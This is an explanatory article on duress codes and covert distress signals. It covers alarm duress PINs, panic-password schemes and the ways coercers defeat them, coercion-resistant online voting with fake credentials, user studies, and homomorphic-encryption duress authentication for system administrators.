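# Duress codes and covert distress signals for coerced operators

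## What a duress signal is and what it needs to work

A duress signal is a covert message in which a person tells someone else that they are being coerced. The person hides the message in an act that appears to obey the coercer. Some burglar alarms have duress signals, and radio agents sent into occupied countries during the Second World War had them too. Writers on security also call them panic passwords, distress passwords or duress codes.

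In an ordinary case, an employee opens an office early in the morning while a man with a knife stands behind her. She types four digits to switch off the alarm. It falls silent and the inner door unlocks as usual, but the digits are a special code she agreed on with the alarm company months before, and entering them has also silently alerted a guard. *Panic Passwords*, by the computer scientists Clark and Hengartner, uses almost the same example, a forced entry in which the code calls the alarm company or the police and still lets the intruder in.

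The employee is the operator, the person with legitimate access whom somebody forces to use it. The man with the knife is the coercer, who could also be a gang or a state. The alarm system is the verifier, the person or machine that receives the code and must recognise it. The guard is the responder, who could also be the police or a company's security team. Clark and Hengartner use only three parties, without a separate responder. The distinction is useful because an alarm system can recognise a code while the guard is asleep and unable to respond.

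A duress code is a duress signal that the parties agree on in advance, such as a PIN, a password, a word or a gesture. A hostage who slips an odd remark into a telephone call is also sending a duress signal, but it isn't a code, because the parties haven't agreed on its meaning and the listener has to guess.

Clark and Hengartner divide what happens after a duress code into an "unobserved reaction" and an "observable response". In the office, the silent alert is the unobserved reaction and the opening door is the observable response. The door protects the operator, because the man with the knife would know what she had done if it stayed shut. *ARMOR* (2026), a design for protecting stored passwords, suggests the same pairing in a second credential that "authenticates normally but raises a silent alarm". It does not evaluate the suggestion.

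Clark and Hengartner assume that the coercer can watch the employee press the keys and knows how the system works, and that only her codes are secret. This is sensible, since manufacturers describe duress codes in public manuals. A duress code therefore has to work even against an intruder who knows that such codes exist.

### The chain from enrolment to response

For the alert to do the employee any good, six things have to go right in order: enrolment, coercion, decision, signal, recognition and response.

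Enrolment, when the operator and verifier agree on the signal, has to happen in safety. Clark and Hengartner point out that a coercer can get around the signal through a password reset, by making the operator apply for a new code while he watches. For serious uses they see no alternative to a "controlled, coercion-free environment", such as a bank branch where a customer goes to set a PIN. Enrolment is also when the operator learns that the signal exists and what will happen if she sends it, so an employee who missed that briefing cannot use a duress code even if the alarm company has one on record.

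Coercion counts as a link because the signal works only against the form of coercion it was designed for. The office code works because the man needs the employee to type a code or tell him what to type. If he has already copied her normal code from a notebook, he does not need her. On a computer system, he may wait until she has logged in and then take over her session, as Clark and Hengartner also mention. In both cases she has no chance to signal.

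The operator then has to decide whether to send the signal, and the equipment can't make that decision for her. She is frightened and has a few seconds to judge whether the man coercing her will notice and whether help will make her position better or worse.

The signal has to reach the verifier without the coercer noticing. An operator can send a keypad code only when someone makes her use the keypad. If the coercer leads her straight to a filing cabinet, she cannot send it.

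Recognition means telling the signal apart from ordinary traffic and mistakes. A keypad controller compares digits, and does so reliably if it was programmed correctly. A human verifier has to remember, perhaps years after the agreement, that a certain word means trouble, and then has to believe it. Belief is harder after many false alarms, meaning duress signals received when nobody is being coerced. The False Alarm Reduction Association's *Model Alarm Ordinance* (2024), a template for American local governments, defines the term slightly differently: an alarm is false when the responding officer investigates the site and finds no evidence of an offence or of an emergency such as fire. Under that definition, a real coercion could be recorded as a false alarm if the intruder had left and the employee was too afraid to speak.

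Finally, a duress signal needs a response. In the association's model, an alarm monitoring company receives the signal and sends a dispatch request to a public safety agency, so the message is passed on at least twice before an officer moves. For the first seven days after a burglar alarm is installed, the model tells alarm companies to ignore signals from the site unless someone has verified an actual offence, but it exempts duress, panic, robbery and holdup signals. The association also describes a procedure in which the monitoring company tries at least twice to reach the alarm user by telephone or text before it requests dispatch. This is a good way to filter out false burglar alarms, but after a duress code, the call could reach the employee while the person coercing her is beside her, and alert him.

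A duress signal fails if any one of the six links fails. For example, if each link worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A cleverer code therefore does little for an organisation that has nobody on duty to receive it.

### Things that resemble a duress signal

A duress alarm is most similar to a panic alarm. The False Alarm Reduction Association defines a panic alarm as an audible signal that someone sets off by hand in a life-threatening emergency, and a duress alarm as a silent signal that the user "is being forced to turn off the system". An audible alarm may frighten an intruder away, but it also tells him who called for help. Under the association's definition, a duress alarm can come from a button as well as a code, so the device does not distinguish the two.

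The term "duress PIN" is also used for a PIN that sends no message. GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, lets the owner set a PIN that erases the device when anyone enters it at a PIN or password prompt. Its developers suggest that an owner could write the PIN on the phone case, so that a thief would try it and wipe the phone. They also warn that a person who uses it under real duress could face physical or legal consequences. According to Android Authority's *GrapheneOS duress PIN could land a man in prison* (2026), US prosecutors have since charged a man who allegedly gave such a PIN to border agents at Atlanta airport. The screen reportedly went blank, flashed several times and appeared to restart, so the agents could see that something had happened, while nobody outside the room learned of it.

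The same goes for the "duress finger" that Schneier (2017), in *Duress Codes for Fingerprint Access Control*, passed on from Mike Specter: one finger unlocks the phone, another disables fingerprint unlocking and a third wipes the contents. These features protect data but don't bring help to the owner, and they may further anger a coercer who wanted the data.

A family password verifies a caller's identity but does not signal duress. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) advises families to create a secret word or phrase "to verify their identity", because criminals can now imitate a relative's voice. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) repeats the advice in a warning about swindlers who claim to hold a hostage and send doctored photographs as proof. A daughter who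 really was held hostage could still give the word correctly, so a family that also wanted to know whether she was free would need a second word, or an agreement about what it means when she leaves out the first.

A duress signal is useful because it reaches someone while the coercion is still going on, or soon enough afterwards for them to limit what the coercer gains. An employee who rings the police once the robbers have left may help to catch them and clear her own name, but her report is not a duress signal because it comes too late to keep them out of the vault.

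### Adding something and leaving something out

A duress signal requires the verifier to notice either something a free operator would never send (a signal by addition) or the absence of something a free operator always sends (a signal by omission). Signals by addition include a special PIN or an agreed word dropped into conversation. Signals by omission usually leave out or alter a security check, which is an agreed feature of a message, such as a deliberate spelling mistake at a fixed place. A night guard's failure to make an hourly telephone call could also be a signal by omission.

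Signaling duress by omission requires less of the operator, who only has to leave out an expected check. It also works when a coercer who doesn't know about the check sends the message himself, because he will leave it out too. An added duress code works only if the operator sends it.

When the duress signal is a missing check, the verifier can't easily tell whether the operator withheld it or forgot it, since free people also forget, especially when they are tired or in a hurry. A verifier who has excused several innocent lapses will be tempted to excuse a real signal, which was a persistent problem in wartime radio. When the signal is an added word, the verifier can trust it if it appears, because a well-chosen word seldom turns up by chance. But its absence doesn't prove that the operator is safe, because the operator may have been too frightened to use it.

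A coercer who suspects a check exists can demand it. The operator may then be able to give an altered one, but whether that works depends on how much the coercer already knows.

### Three forms of coercion

*Ask for Alice* (2023), a paper on covert distress signals online, describes a coercion attack as physically forcing a user to reveal their secrets. That description fits an attacker with a knife, but it is too narrow for much of what follows, because coercion can also work through relatives held hostage nearby or through a state that never comes near the operator.

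An armed coercer in the room with the operator is watching them and short of time. OSAC's *Kidnapping*, a guide from the US State Department's overseas security service, describes the "express kidnapping", in which a criminal threatens a victim and takes them to a cash machine to withdraw as much as possible. It is usually over quickly, although some kidnappers hold the victim past midnight to collect a second day's limit. The operator has to signal while the coercer watches, but the responder knows where to go, and the operator and coercer are in the same place.

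OSAC uses the term "tiger kidnapping" for cases in which criminals take a hostage to make someone else act for them, such as by opening a bank vault or unlocking an office after hours. In a 2015 Irish case, criminals seized the family of an armoured-truck company employee and made him steal cash from his truck during his route. They released the family once he handed over the money.

A bank operator coerced by threats to hostages held elsewhere may be alone at the keypad and physically able to send a signal with ease, but responding to it is difficult. A basic alarm sends help to the bank instead of to the hostages, and an accomplice watching the street can telephone the captors when a patrol car arrives. The responder needs to know that there are hostages, which a simple duress PIN does not convey.

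State pressure from a distance has no fixed location or deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* lists online intimidation and surveillance among the methods that governments use against people abroad, along with "coercion by proxy", which means threatening relatives or associates who remain in the country of origin. Freedom House, an American organisation that studies political freedom, adds that authoritarian states can quickly identify those relatives by monitoring social media, private communications and text messages.

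Clark and Hengartner distinguish a coercer who must leave by a certain time from one who can keep up the pressure indefinitely, such as an employer who pressures an employee over a vote. A state can also keep up the pressure, and is far more dangerous. Its target may be able to speak freely to a colleague, in which case hiding a code in a login adds little. But the security team has nowhere to send a guard. It can withdraw the operator's access, which protects whatever the state was after, but if the state is threatening the operator's family, they remain in danger.

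### Model weights and the two-person rule

A coercer may want something other than cash, such as the weights of an AI model. Weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's involvement. Because weights are data, an employee with the right access could hand them over without opening a vault or leaving a desk.

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part before a sensitive act can go ahead. Stratfor (2006), a private intelligence firm, recommended an arrangement of this kind to businesses worried about tiger kidnapping in Ireland. Criminals then have to control two employees, who probably live in different houses. The rule can block the act even if nobody sends a signal, but without one the second employee may not know that the first is being coerced.

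## Duress PINs and passwords, and how a coercer can defeat them

Commercial security alarms already offered a second PIN for signalling duress in 2008, when Clark and Hengartner asked how easily a coercer could defeat one. They found almost no published research on the question, though they noted that any work by armies or intelligence services would be secret. Most of what they found was in patents. One described a cash machine that shows the customer a list of words, including one she chose beforehand. Picking any other word signals duress and limits how much cash she can withdraw.

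Their model divides all possible passwords into valid and invalid ones. An invalid password only produces an error, which the coercer can see. The valid ones are the operator's normal password and one or more duress passwords. When the verifier receives a duress password, it can change the hidden reaction, the visible response or both. For example, an office alarm changes only the hidden reaction, while a bank that just lowers a customer's withdrawal limit changes only the visible response.

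### What the coercer can do and what he wants

The coercer in this model knows the system and watches the operator type. He can also make her log in again with a different password each time (an iteration attack), unless the system prevents it. Or he can make her write down all the passwords she knows, then pick one at random himself (a forced-randomisation attack), so that it no longer matters which one she had planned to use. Clark and Hengartner assume that a coercer could do these things, not that every coercer will, and ask whether the scheme survives.

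How much these powers help the coercer depends on the situation, which the model describes with four parameters. These include how long he can keep up the pressure and whether the verifier changes the reaction or the response.

The coercer's goal also makes a large difference, and a scheme that stops a burglar can be useless to a coerced voter. If a burglar cannot get away before the police arrive, a single duress code ruins his plan by setting off a silent alarm, however many times the employee enters her normal code afterwards. Someone who forces a voter to vote online needs only one vote to count, so he still succeeds if she enters ten duress passwords and then her real one.

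The remaining parameter is whether the operator wants to deceive the coercer. Under threat, she hides which password she is using and he tries to find out. A voter selling her vote instead wants to prove to the buyer that her password is the normal one. Clark and Hengartner call the first case screening and the second signalling, a term unrelated to duress signals. A good scheme keeps the coercer from finding out and the voter from proving it, so a buyer may be paying for a vote that will never count.

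### Two passwords at the office door

The ordinary duress PIN is a two-password scheme, in which the operator has a normal password and a duress password that both appear to work. Clark and Hengartner suggest that an employee could make the duress PIN by swapping the last two digits of her normal one. If her normal PIN is 4071, entering 4017 opens the office and alerts the guard.

An iteration attack, in which the burglar makes her enter both codes, does not help him here. If she enters the duress code first, the alert has already gone out, and if she enters the normal code first, making her enter the other one sends the alert he wanted to avoid. The attack also fails when a duress password erases files, because he cannot undo the erasure. His best option is to make her tell him both codes and pick one at random, which gives him a 50% chance of entering the normal code and sending no alert.

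Swapping the last two digits of the PIN is a good rule for making a duress code, because a burglar who knows the rule and has both codes still can't tell which is which. For example, 4071 and 4017 are each the other with its last two digits swapped. If the rule were to add one to the last digit, the burglar would know that 4072 is the duress code and 4071 the real one. Swapping fails for a PIN that ends in a repeated digit, because the duress code would be the same as the PIN. A reverse PIN at a cash machine fails for a number like 7337 for the same reason.

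More duress codes lower the burglar's odds. If the operator has k of them, he chooses among k + 1 valid codes and has a 1/(k + 1) chance of picking the normal one. That is 1/2 with one duress code, 1/4 with three and 1/10 with nine. This assumes she gives him the full list. He knows the system, so he knows how many codes each employee has. If she replaces the normal code with an invented one and he picks it, the keypad will show an error. She also has to remember every extra code, probably without ever using it.

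Clark and Hengartner think an even chance of being caught is enough to deter most burglars. This is plausible for a burglar who could rob a different office instead. A gang that has spent weeks preparing to rob a particular vault might accept those odds, especially if it expects the guard to be slow.

### Locking the account at the cash machine

The two-password scheme does much worse when the coercer can tolerate an alarm. Clark and Hengartner imagine a cash machine that responds to a duress PIN by alerting the police and paying out marked notes. The robber expects to be gone before the police arrive. He can't recognise marked notes on the spot, so he makes the customer withdraw twice with two different PINs. One withdrawal must pay out unmarked notes, which he can identify at home.

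Giving the customer more duress PINs only slows the coercer down. If the customer has k duress PINs and one normal PIN, a coercer with time to try them all is certain to reach the normal one, on average after (k + 2)/2 attempts. With nine duress PINs, that is an average of 5.5 withdrawals.

Clark and Hengartner therefore have the bank freeze the account for longer than the robber can wait if anyone enters two different valid PINs within a set period. They warn against the more obvious design, in which the duress PIN alone freezes the account, because the robber could then threaten to hurt the customer if the account freezes. With their design, the account freezes after the second PIN whichever one she used first, so he learns nothing from the freeze. He can still pick one of her two PINs at random and get unmarked money half the time.

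The lock also has a gap just after an uncoerced withdrawal. Suppose a robber watches a customer take out cash and then forces her back to the machine. He knows she just used her normal PIN, so if the account now freezes, she must have entered the duress PIN, and his threat works again. This gap is serious for cash machines, because a robber waiting beside one mostly meets people who have just used it.

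The lock also works poorly against a coercer who has plenty of time. An employer who wants to control an employee's vote can wait until the account reopens. He can also use the lock to keep her from voting, by making her enter two passwords repeatedly until the election is over.

### More duress passwords than anyone can list

A patient coercer, such as an employer or an intrusive partner, will eventually exhaust any short list of passwords. Clark and Hengartner consider a scheme without a list, which they call P-Compliment, where the voter has one normal password and every other password is a duress password. The election server accepts them all but silently discards any vote cast with a duress password. Forced randomisation also fails against this scheme, because the voter can write down as many invented passwords as the coercer wants and leave out the real one, and he cannot tell that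 it is missing.

If every wrong password counts as a duress password, a voter who is not being coerced but mistypes hers loses her vote and sees no error. Clark and Hengartner point out that she could vote several times to be safe, but this only works because a discarded vote does no harm. In an office with four-digit PINs, the same rule would make 9,999 of the 10,000 possible codes duress codes, and every mistyped PIN would send out the guard.

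They argue that a better rule needs many duress passwords and many invalid ones, mixed closely enough that a typing mistake in the normal password usually produces an invalid one. The rule also has to be simple enough for a frightened person to apply. They propose measuring how close two passwords are with the Damerau-Levenshtein distance, the number of inserted, deleted, substituted or swapped characters needed to turn one into the other.

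Some US government agencies reportedly combine a password with a PIN, though the source for this is a private conversation. The right password with the wrong PIN signals duress, and a wrong password produces an error. This catches some mistakes, but a mistyped PIN still raises a false alarm. The operator must also reveal her real password to send the signal, which leaves the coercer with only the PIN to guess.

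Their own proposal, 5-Dictionary, uses five dictionary words as the password. Any other five dictionary words signal duress, and anything else is invalid. The Unix dictionary they use has about 25,000 words, so there are 25,000⁵ possible passwords, or roughly 10²². That gives about 73 bits of entropy if the operator picks her words at random, but people tend not to, so the actual entropy is usually lower.

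With 5-Dictionary, an operator who types "hpuse" for "house" gets an error and tries again. If she types "horse", she unknowingly sends a duress signal. Clark and Hengartner expected the scheme to catch a considerable share of typing mistakes, but they had no data and said that someone would have to collect it. The 73-bit figure also depends on treating the same words in a different order as a different password, so an operator who remembers her words but mixes up their order raises a false alarm too.

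A variant called 5-Click replaces the words with pictures. The operator clicks on one valid spot in each of five images, such as a particular car in a photograph of a car park, and clicking on a different car signals duress. Clark and Hengartner show everyone the same five images in the same order. In some other picture passwords, each click determines the next image, which helps honest users notice a mistake. A coercer could exploit this by asking the operator to predict the next image, which she could do only for her normal password.

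Even if a user has an unlimited supply of duress passwords, a patient coercer can test her by asking for her password today and again next month. If she has forgotten the five words she made up the first time, she will have to explain why her password has changed.

### False information is harder to invent than a false password

An office door opens the same way after the normal code or the duress code, so a burglar can't tell from the door which one was entered. A coercer who wants information can compare what each password gives him. Clark and Hengartner give the example of an employee whose login opens a database of credit card numbers. Under coercion, she would like the server to show realistic false numbers or send the coercer to a decoy server.

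In a two-password scheme, a coercer can make the operator log in twice with different passwords and get two lists of cards. If the lists differ, one of them is real. The coercer may not know which, but he has both and can find out later by trying to buy something with a card from each.

If passwords consist of five dictionary words, the victim can produce as many duress passwords as the coercer demands, but the server then needs as many false lists. Only one password brings up the real data, so any list that appears under two different passwords must be false. The coercer would therefore identify a single decoy as soon as a second duress password brought it up. A secret stock of decoys only delays detection. If the server draws at random from 100 false lists, the chance of a repeat passes 50% at the thirteenth login. The coercer can discard each list that repeats and keep demanding another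 password. Clark and Hengartner also doubt that the size of the stock can fairly be treated as a secret, since they assume that the coercer knows how the system works.

The server would therefore have to produce fresh, believable data each time. False card numbers are easy to generate, but a thief can test them within minutes. False correspondence is harder to check, but it is also much harder to write, particularly if the coercer already knows some of the people in it. Clark and Hengartner offer no general solution and think each situation will need its own.

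### Why the password has to come from somewhere safe

A coercer who can force a password reset doesn't need to defeat any of these schemes, so serious uses need enrolment somewhere safe. For less serious uses, Clark and Hengartner suggest that an organisation could issue passwords and never reset them, which would give the coercer only one chance to be present at enrolment.

The same problem has appeared with passkeys, cryptographic login keys that replace typed passwords. *A Framework for Abusability Analysis* examined 19 services that accept passkeys, assuming an abuser who can handle the victim's devices and force the victim to disclose a PIN. In the worst cases, flaws in major services let the abuser keep access to the account and left the victim no way to secure it again.

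Designers of online voting have looked for a scheme that needs no safe meeting at the start, because many voters will never visit an office. One attempt, Loki, lets people vote repeatedly and uses each voter's own voting history in place of a password. With each ballot, the voter includes a hidden list of which earlier ballots she cast freely. The server counts the ballot if the list is correct and ignores it if the list is false, so she can give a coercer a false list.

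Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026), in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, showed that a coercer can often guess that history, especially early in an election. A correct guess lets him cast a ballot that the server treats as freely given. They also studied last-minute coercion, in which the coercer stays until voting closes and leaves the voter no private moment to correct her vote. They proved that a large class of voting protocols, including every earlier coercion-resistant design they knew of, cannot prevent it unless the voter and the election authority already share a secret. They repaired Loki by bringing back a secret credential agreed in advance.

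*TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) requires voters to register in person, which gives them time away from a coercer in a booth at the registration office. Each voter leaves with a real voting credential on paper and as many fake ones as she wants. A fake credential works like a duress password, since it appears to cast the vote a coercer demands but the election server discards that vote. It does not summon help.

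TRIP also addresses a problem that Clark and Hengartner left open, which is that the operator may not trust the verifier. A dishonest election office could give a voter only fake credentials. She would want proof that one of hers is real, but she could then show that proof to a coercer. TRIP instead convinces her through the order of steps in the booth. For a real credential, a machine first prints a code that commits it to a certain value. The voter then picks an envelope at random and scans its code, and the machine has to print an answer that fits both codes. For a fake credential, she scans the envelope first, so the machine already has the envelope's code and can forge a matching set. Both printouts later pass the same mathematical check. Only the voter saw which order the machine followed, and she can't prove it to anyone else.

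### What people make of these schemes

*The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) surveyed 281 people about duress passwords. Respondents thought they belonged in critical societal systems and institutions, because a successful attack there could do great harm. They also saw a use for them in personal accounts such as banking. The survey collected opinions on where duress passwords would be useful, so it cannot show whether respondents would remember one.

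*Voting Under Pressure* (Nissen, Hilt and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people in Denmark and Germany in the summer of 2024. The interviewers described six defences against voter coercion in plain language and asked whether each would work and whether an ordinary voter could manage it. One defence was fake credentials. In another, signal-based nullification, the voter agrees on a signal with a trusted helper, who cancels her vote on seeing it. This is closer to an ordinary duress signal than fake credentials are.

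The participants interviewed by Nissen and colleagues raised many of the weaknesses that Clark and Hengartner had identified in theory. All but one of the 26 worried about how much the coercer would know, since the public would have to learn how the defence worked. Twenty said that the voter would have to lie convincingly. Nine noted that a typing mistake with a fake-credential system could make an uncoerced voter lose her vote. Memory came up in 25 of the interviews. Participants thought that voters would write their secrets down and that a coercer might find the note. In an earlier experiment that Nissen and colleagues cite, Christiano and colleagues had seen participants write their secrets down.

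Twenty-three participants disliked the idea of depending on a helper, partly because the helper might turn out to be the coercer, and some expected helpers to see signals where there were none.

Sixteen participants worried about last-minute coercion, and some of them had this worry about a defence that works like Loki. The interviewers attributed this to a misunderstanding, because the defence's designers had built in protection against last-minute coercion. Given the attack by Qiao and colleagues, the participants seem to have been right to worry.

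The interviewees were well-educated people aged 22 to 30 who judged descriptions and never used a real system. The interviews are good evidence of what worries people about such schemes but weak evidence of how well anyone would use them. Nissen and colleagues recommend pictures instead of long codes because people remember pictures better. They also suggest a standard message asking the voter to check what she has typed, because the system can't show her whether it was right.

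### Experiments with fake voting credentials

In *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024), Merino, Azhir and colleagues tested how people performed in practice. They set up a registration machine in a suburban park near Boston and paid 150 passers-by, aged 19 to 83, $20 each to take part. Participants watched a short film, made their credentials, marked the envelopes with a pen to tell them apart, and then voted in a mock election on a phone. A control group of 30 saw only real credentials, while the other 120 also learned about fake ones.

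Of those 120 people, 96% understood what a fake credential was for, and 92 chose to make at least one. Just over half said they would do so in a real election. Across all 150 participants, 83% registered and voted correctly without help.

Of the 92 people who made fake credentials, 91 knew how to tell their credentials apart on the first attempt at a quiz at the machine. A few minutes later, when the researchers asked them to vote with the real one, nine failed. One had accidentally thrown it away, and the other eight used the wrong credential even though they had marked theirs distinctly. This matters for duress codes because someone who is not being coerced but enters the code by mistake raises a false alarm, and about one in ten people here made the equivalent mistake on the first try. With only 92 people, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. Practice would presumably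 lower it, since an employee types her normal PIN every day.

The error rate may also include a few people who voted with a fake credential on purpose. Merino and colleagues noticed some participants hiding their credentials under the table, and wondered whether they saw the researcher as a coercer.

Two of the groups used a dishonest machine that secretly gave them a fake credential instead of the real one. Of those who had seen the ordinary film, 10% reported it to the researcher, compared with 47% of those whose film had warned them about hacked machines. The order of steps in the booth therefore protects voters as a group, because a dishonest office would soon attract complaints, but an individual voter will often miss the swap.

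In an earlier experiment, summarised by Merino and colleagues, Neto and colleagues asked 80 people aged 18 to 39 from a university to cast both real and fake votes. Everyone who received the real credential on a memory stick or by email succeeded, compared with 85% of those who set a password in person. The groups were small, but the result, like the interviews, suggests that memory is the weak point.

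Merino's doctoral thesis, *Votegral* (2025), develops the system further but relies on the same Boston experiment for its main evidence about users. It keeps an option that TRIP included in 2022 for voters who could not safely hide a real credential at home. In the booth, such a voter can assign her vote to a political party and leave with only fake credentials, so a coercer who searches her finds none that work. The election authority publishes how many people did this, which gives the public a rough count of voters who felt unsafe. A quarter of the Boston participants said that they or someone they knew had experienced some form of voter coercion, most often from family, so the people who most need this option may live with their coercer.

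### Remembering a duress code when frightened

The Boston participants were calm and had made their credentials a few minutes earlier. A real operator who needs her duress code will be in danger and may have agreed on it years before. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether people can recall a duress password under stress.

The closest study to a test of password recall under coercion is *Investigation of the Effect of Fear and Stress on Password Choice* (Fordyce, Green and Groß, 2018). In one experiment, 34 people watched frightening and cheerful film clips on different days. In a second, another 50 people did mental arithmetic and a handgrip test and were judged by an observer. Participants chose a password after each session, and neither fear nor stress measurably changed password strength. But choosing a new password is a different task from recalling an old one, and watching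 a scene from *The Silence of the Lambs* is not much like being threatened with a knife.

In *When your security is too secure*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Gutmann (2025) quotes Jon Callas's objection that people under real duress are "most likely to make an error", particularly with a code they have never rehearsed. Gutmann agrees, and compares duress codes with other emergency systems that require people to do something complicated correctly on their first try. Callas's objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the scheme. In a two-password scheme, a frightened employee who misremembers her duress PIN gets an error message in front of the coercer. Under P-Compliment, she can type almost anything and still send the signal, but her colleagues raise a false alarm whenever they mistype on an ordinary day. With 5-Dictionary, she doesn't need to recall a duress code,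 but she does have to think of five words and spell them correctly while the coercer watches.

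## Signals hidden from administrators, and detection from the body

The duress schemes described so far work only if the coercer can't look inside the verifier. A burglar can watch an employee type, but he can't look in the alarm controller to see which of her codes is the duress code. Someone trying to get into a company's computers may already control one system administrator. He can then read the password file, the alarm settings and the logs, and use them to check what the next administrator tells him.

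Suppose a server keeps two passwords for each administrator, one of which raises an alarm. It stores each as a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the password. A coercer who can read the hashes can scramble the password his victim gives him in the same way and look for a match. If it matches the entry that triggers the alarm, he knows before she logs in that she gave him the duress password. An outgoing alert sent only after a duress login can also give her away, because it stands out in the network traffic. *Ask for Alice* points out that earlier schemes with a second secret allow for a coercer who handles the victim's device but assume that he can't watch the network.

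Stefanov and Atallah (2010), in *Duress Detection for Authentication Attacks Against Multiple Administrators*, required that a coercer be unable to tell a cooperating victim from a resisting one, even when he holds several people and only some of them cooperate. Harsha and Atallah (2019), in the research poster *Duress Authentication via Partially Homomorphic Encryption*, assumed a coercer who knows the system, controls several administrators, has full access to the machines, monitors all the traffic and can demand unlimited answers from his victims. The only restriction is that he never does anything certain to set off a duress signal.

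### One word from a list

Harsha and Atallah found that existing duress logins were either hard to use or easy to bypass. People struggle to remember a second password. Some schemes have the user alter her normal password instead, but if she signals by changing a digit at the end, mistyping that digit raises a false alarm. If she moves the first letter to the end, "Securepassword123" becomes "ecurepassword123S", which anyone can see is wrong. Swapping the last two digits of a PIN avoids this problem only because a PIN contains no words to misspell.

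Stefanov and Atallah's solution was a keyword. The user keeps her ordinary password, and the system also assigns her one word from a fixed list. At each login she enters the password and then a word, which the system handles in one of three ways:

- her assigned word means that all is well;
- any other word on the list lets her in and signals duress;
- a word that isn't on the list produces an error, because it is probably a typing mistake.

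The operator has only one extra word to remember, and under coercion she can name any other word on the list. The coercer may have the whole list, but he can't tell from it which word is hers. If he distrusts her and picks at random from a list of 200 words, he has a 0.5% chance of entering the right one. The iteration and forced-randomisation attacks that Clark and Hengartner describe help him little, since almost every extra word he tries sends another alarm.

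The words on the list should differ by many letters, so that a likely typo doesn't turn one into another. Harsha and Atallah suggest the names of birds. An employee whose word is "pelican" might type "pelicna", which isn't on the list, and the system would ask her again. A careful designer would still leave out some birds, because names like "kite" and "kiwi" differ by only two letters. Such a list is an improvement on a scheme like 5-Dictionary, which accepts the whole English vocabulary, including similar words such as "house" and "horse". It doesn't help an employee who forgets that her word is "pelican" and types "heron".

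### An alarm that only an outsider can read

The keyword scheme still has to record that someone entered the wrong word, and an administrator might read the record. Harsha and Atallah store the record encrypted on the server and give the key to an outside body, which they call the duress authority. It could be the police or an alarm company. They also allow for an authority inside the same organisation, but then the coercer might be able to reach whoever holds the key.

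Their method uses partially homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do one kind of arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In their example, the server can multiply two encrypted numbers and get the encrypted product without having access to any of the three unencrypted values.

During setup, the authority assigns each user a random number and keeps the numbers in a private list. The server stores an encrypted copy of the user's number beside her password hash. It also stores an encrypted inverse of her keyword, the number that cancels the keyword when the two are multiplied.

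At login, the server rejects a wrong password, then checks that the word entered is on the list. If it is, the server encrypts the word, multiplies it by the encrypted inverse and the encrypted random number, and stores the result in place of the old encrypted random number. Any listed word lets the user in. Her own keyword cancels with its inverse, so the number under the encryption stays the same, while any other listed word changes it.

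The encryption adds fresh randomness at each login, so the stored record changes every time, even after a normal login. An administrator who compares the file before and after cannot tell whether the operator signaled duress. The authority decrypts the record and compares it with its private list, and a mismatch means duress. No special message leaves the building when the operator signals.

This simplified example uses small numbers and leaves out the encryption to show how this works. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing every result by 23 and keeping only the remainder. Suppose the user's keyword is 5 and her random number is 7. The inverse of 5 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70, which leaves a remainder of 1.

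| Login | Word entered | Calculation | New stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, her keyword | 7 × 14 × 5 = 490 | 7 |
| 2 | 6, a duress word | 7 × 14 × 6 = 588 | 13 |
| 3 | 5, her keyword | 13 × 14 × 5 = 910 | 13 |
| 4 | 8, another duress word | 13 × 14 × 8 = 1,456 | 7 |

The third login shows that the alarm persists. Once the stored value has changed to 13, normal logins leave it at 13, so the coercer can't clear the alarm by making her log in again properly, and the authority will find it the next time it checks.

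The scheme has a flaw. At the fourth login, the second duress word cancels the first, because 6 × 8 = 48 and 5 × 5 = 25 both leave a remainder of 2. If the authority checks only after that login, it finds the expected 7. A coercer could also clear the alarm without knowing the keyword by making the operator enter the same wrong word 22 times, since in this small group that always returns the value to 7.

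Real encryption uses groups whose sizes run to hundreds of digits, so no one could log in often enough for the repetition trick to work. If each word on the list stands for a random number from the group, a second word is also extremely unlikely to cancel a given duress word, because only one number in the group would do so.

But size alone isn't enough. If the designer numbers the words 1, 2, 3 and so on, a user whose keyword is 6 can cancel her own alarm in any group by entering 4 and then 9, because 4 × 9 = 6 × 6. Paillier encryption, an example given in the poster's abstract, adds the hidden numbers instead of multiplying them, so a user whose keyword is 5 could cancel her alarm by entering 4 and then 6. Harsha and Atallah leave open how to turn words into numbers, so the designer would have to choose the numbers at random or test every pair.

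### What an administrator could still do

The encrypted record hides the alarm, but a coercer with full access to the server could try to remove it. He could copy the user's record before the forced login and restore it afterwards, without needing to read the number inside. If the authority checked for identical records, he could multiply the copy by a fresh encryption of 1, which changes the record's appearance but not the hidden number. The poster describes no defence against this. As a remedy, the server could send each updated record to the authority immediately after every login, normal or duress, so that the traffic didn't reveal which kind had occurred. The coercer would then have to block the message, and the authority could treat a missing one as a warning.

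He could also learn the keyword in advance, because the program that checks whether a word is on the list has to read the word. Harsha and Atallah require that spyware installed before any signal is sent be unable to reveal who sends one, and the stored file meets that requirement. Spyware in the login program, however, would record the user's usual word over a few weeks of ordinary logins, and any other word would then stand out.

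Detection is also delayed, because the authority discovers the signal only when it checks, and until then the forced login gives the coercer real access. Harsha and Atallah suggest a single flag for the whole system, which would make frequent checks easy. An hourly check might be enough for a hostage held overnight, but it would do little to stop a coercer from using an administrator's account to copy files in ten minutes.

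Harsha and Atallah describe the system as "likely easy to use" under duress, but report no user tests. Stefanov and Atallah did build their system, which they designed to be added to existing login systems without changing those systems' internals.

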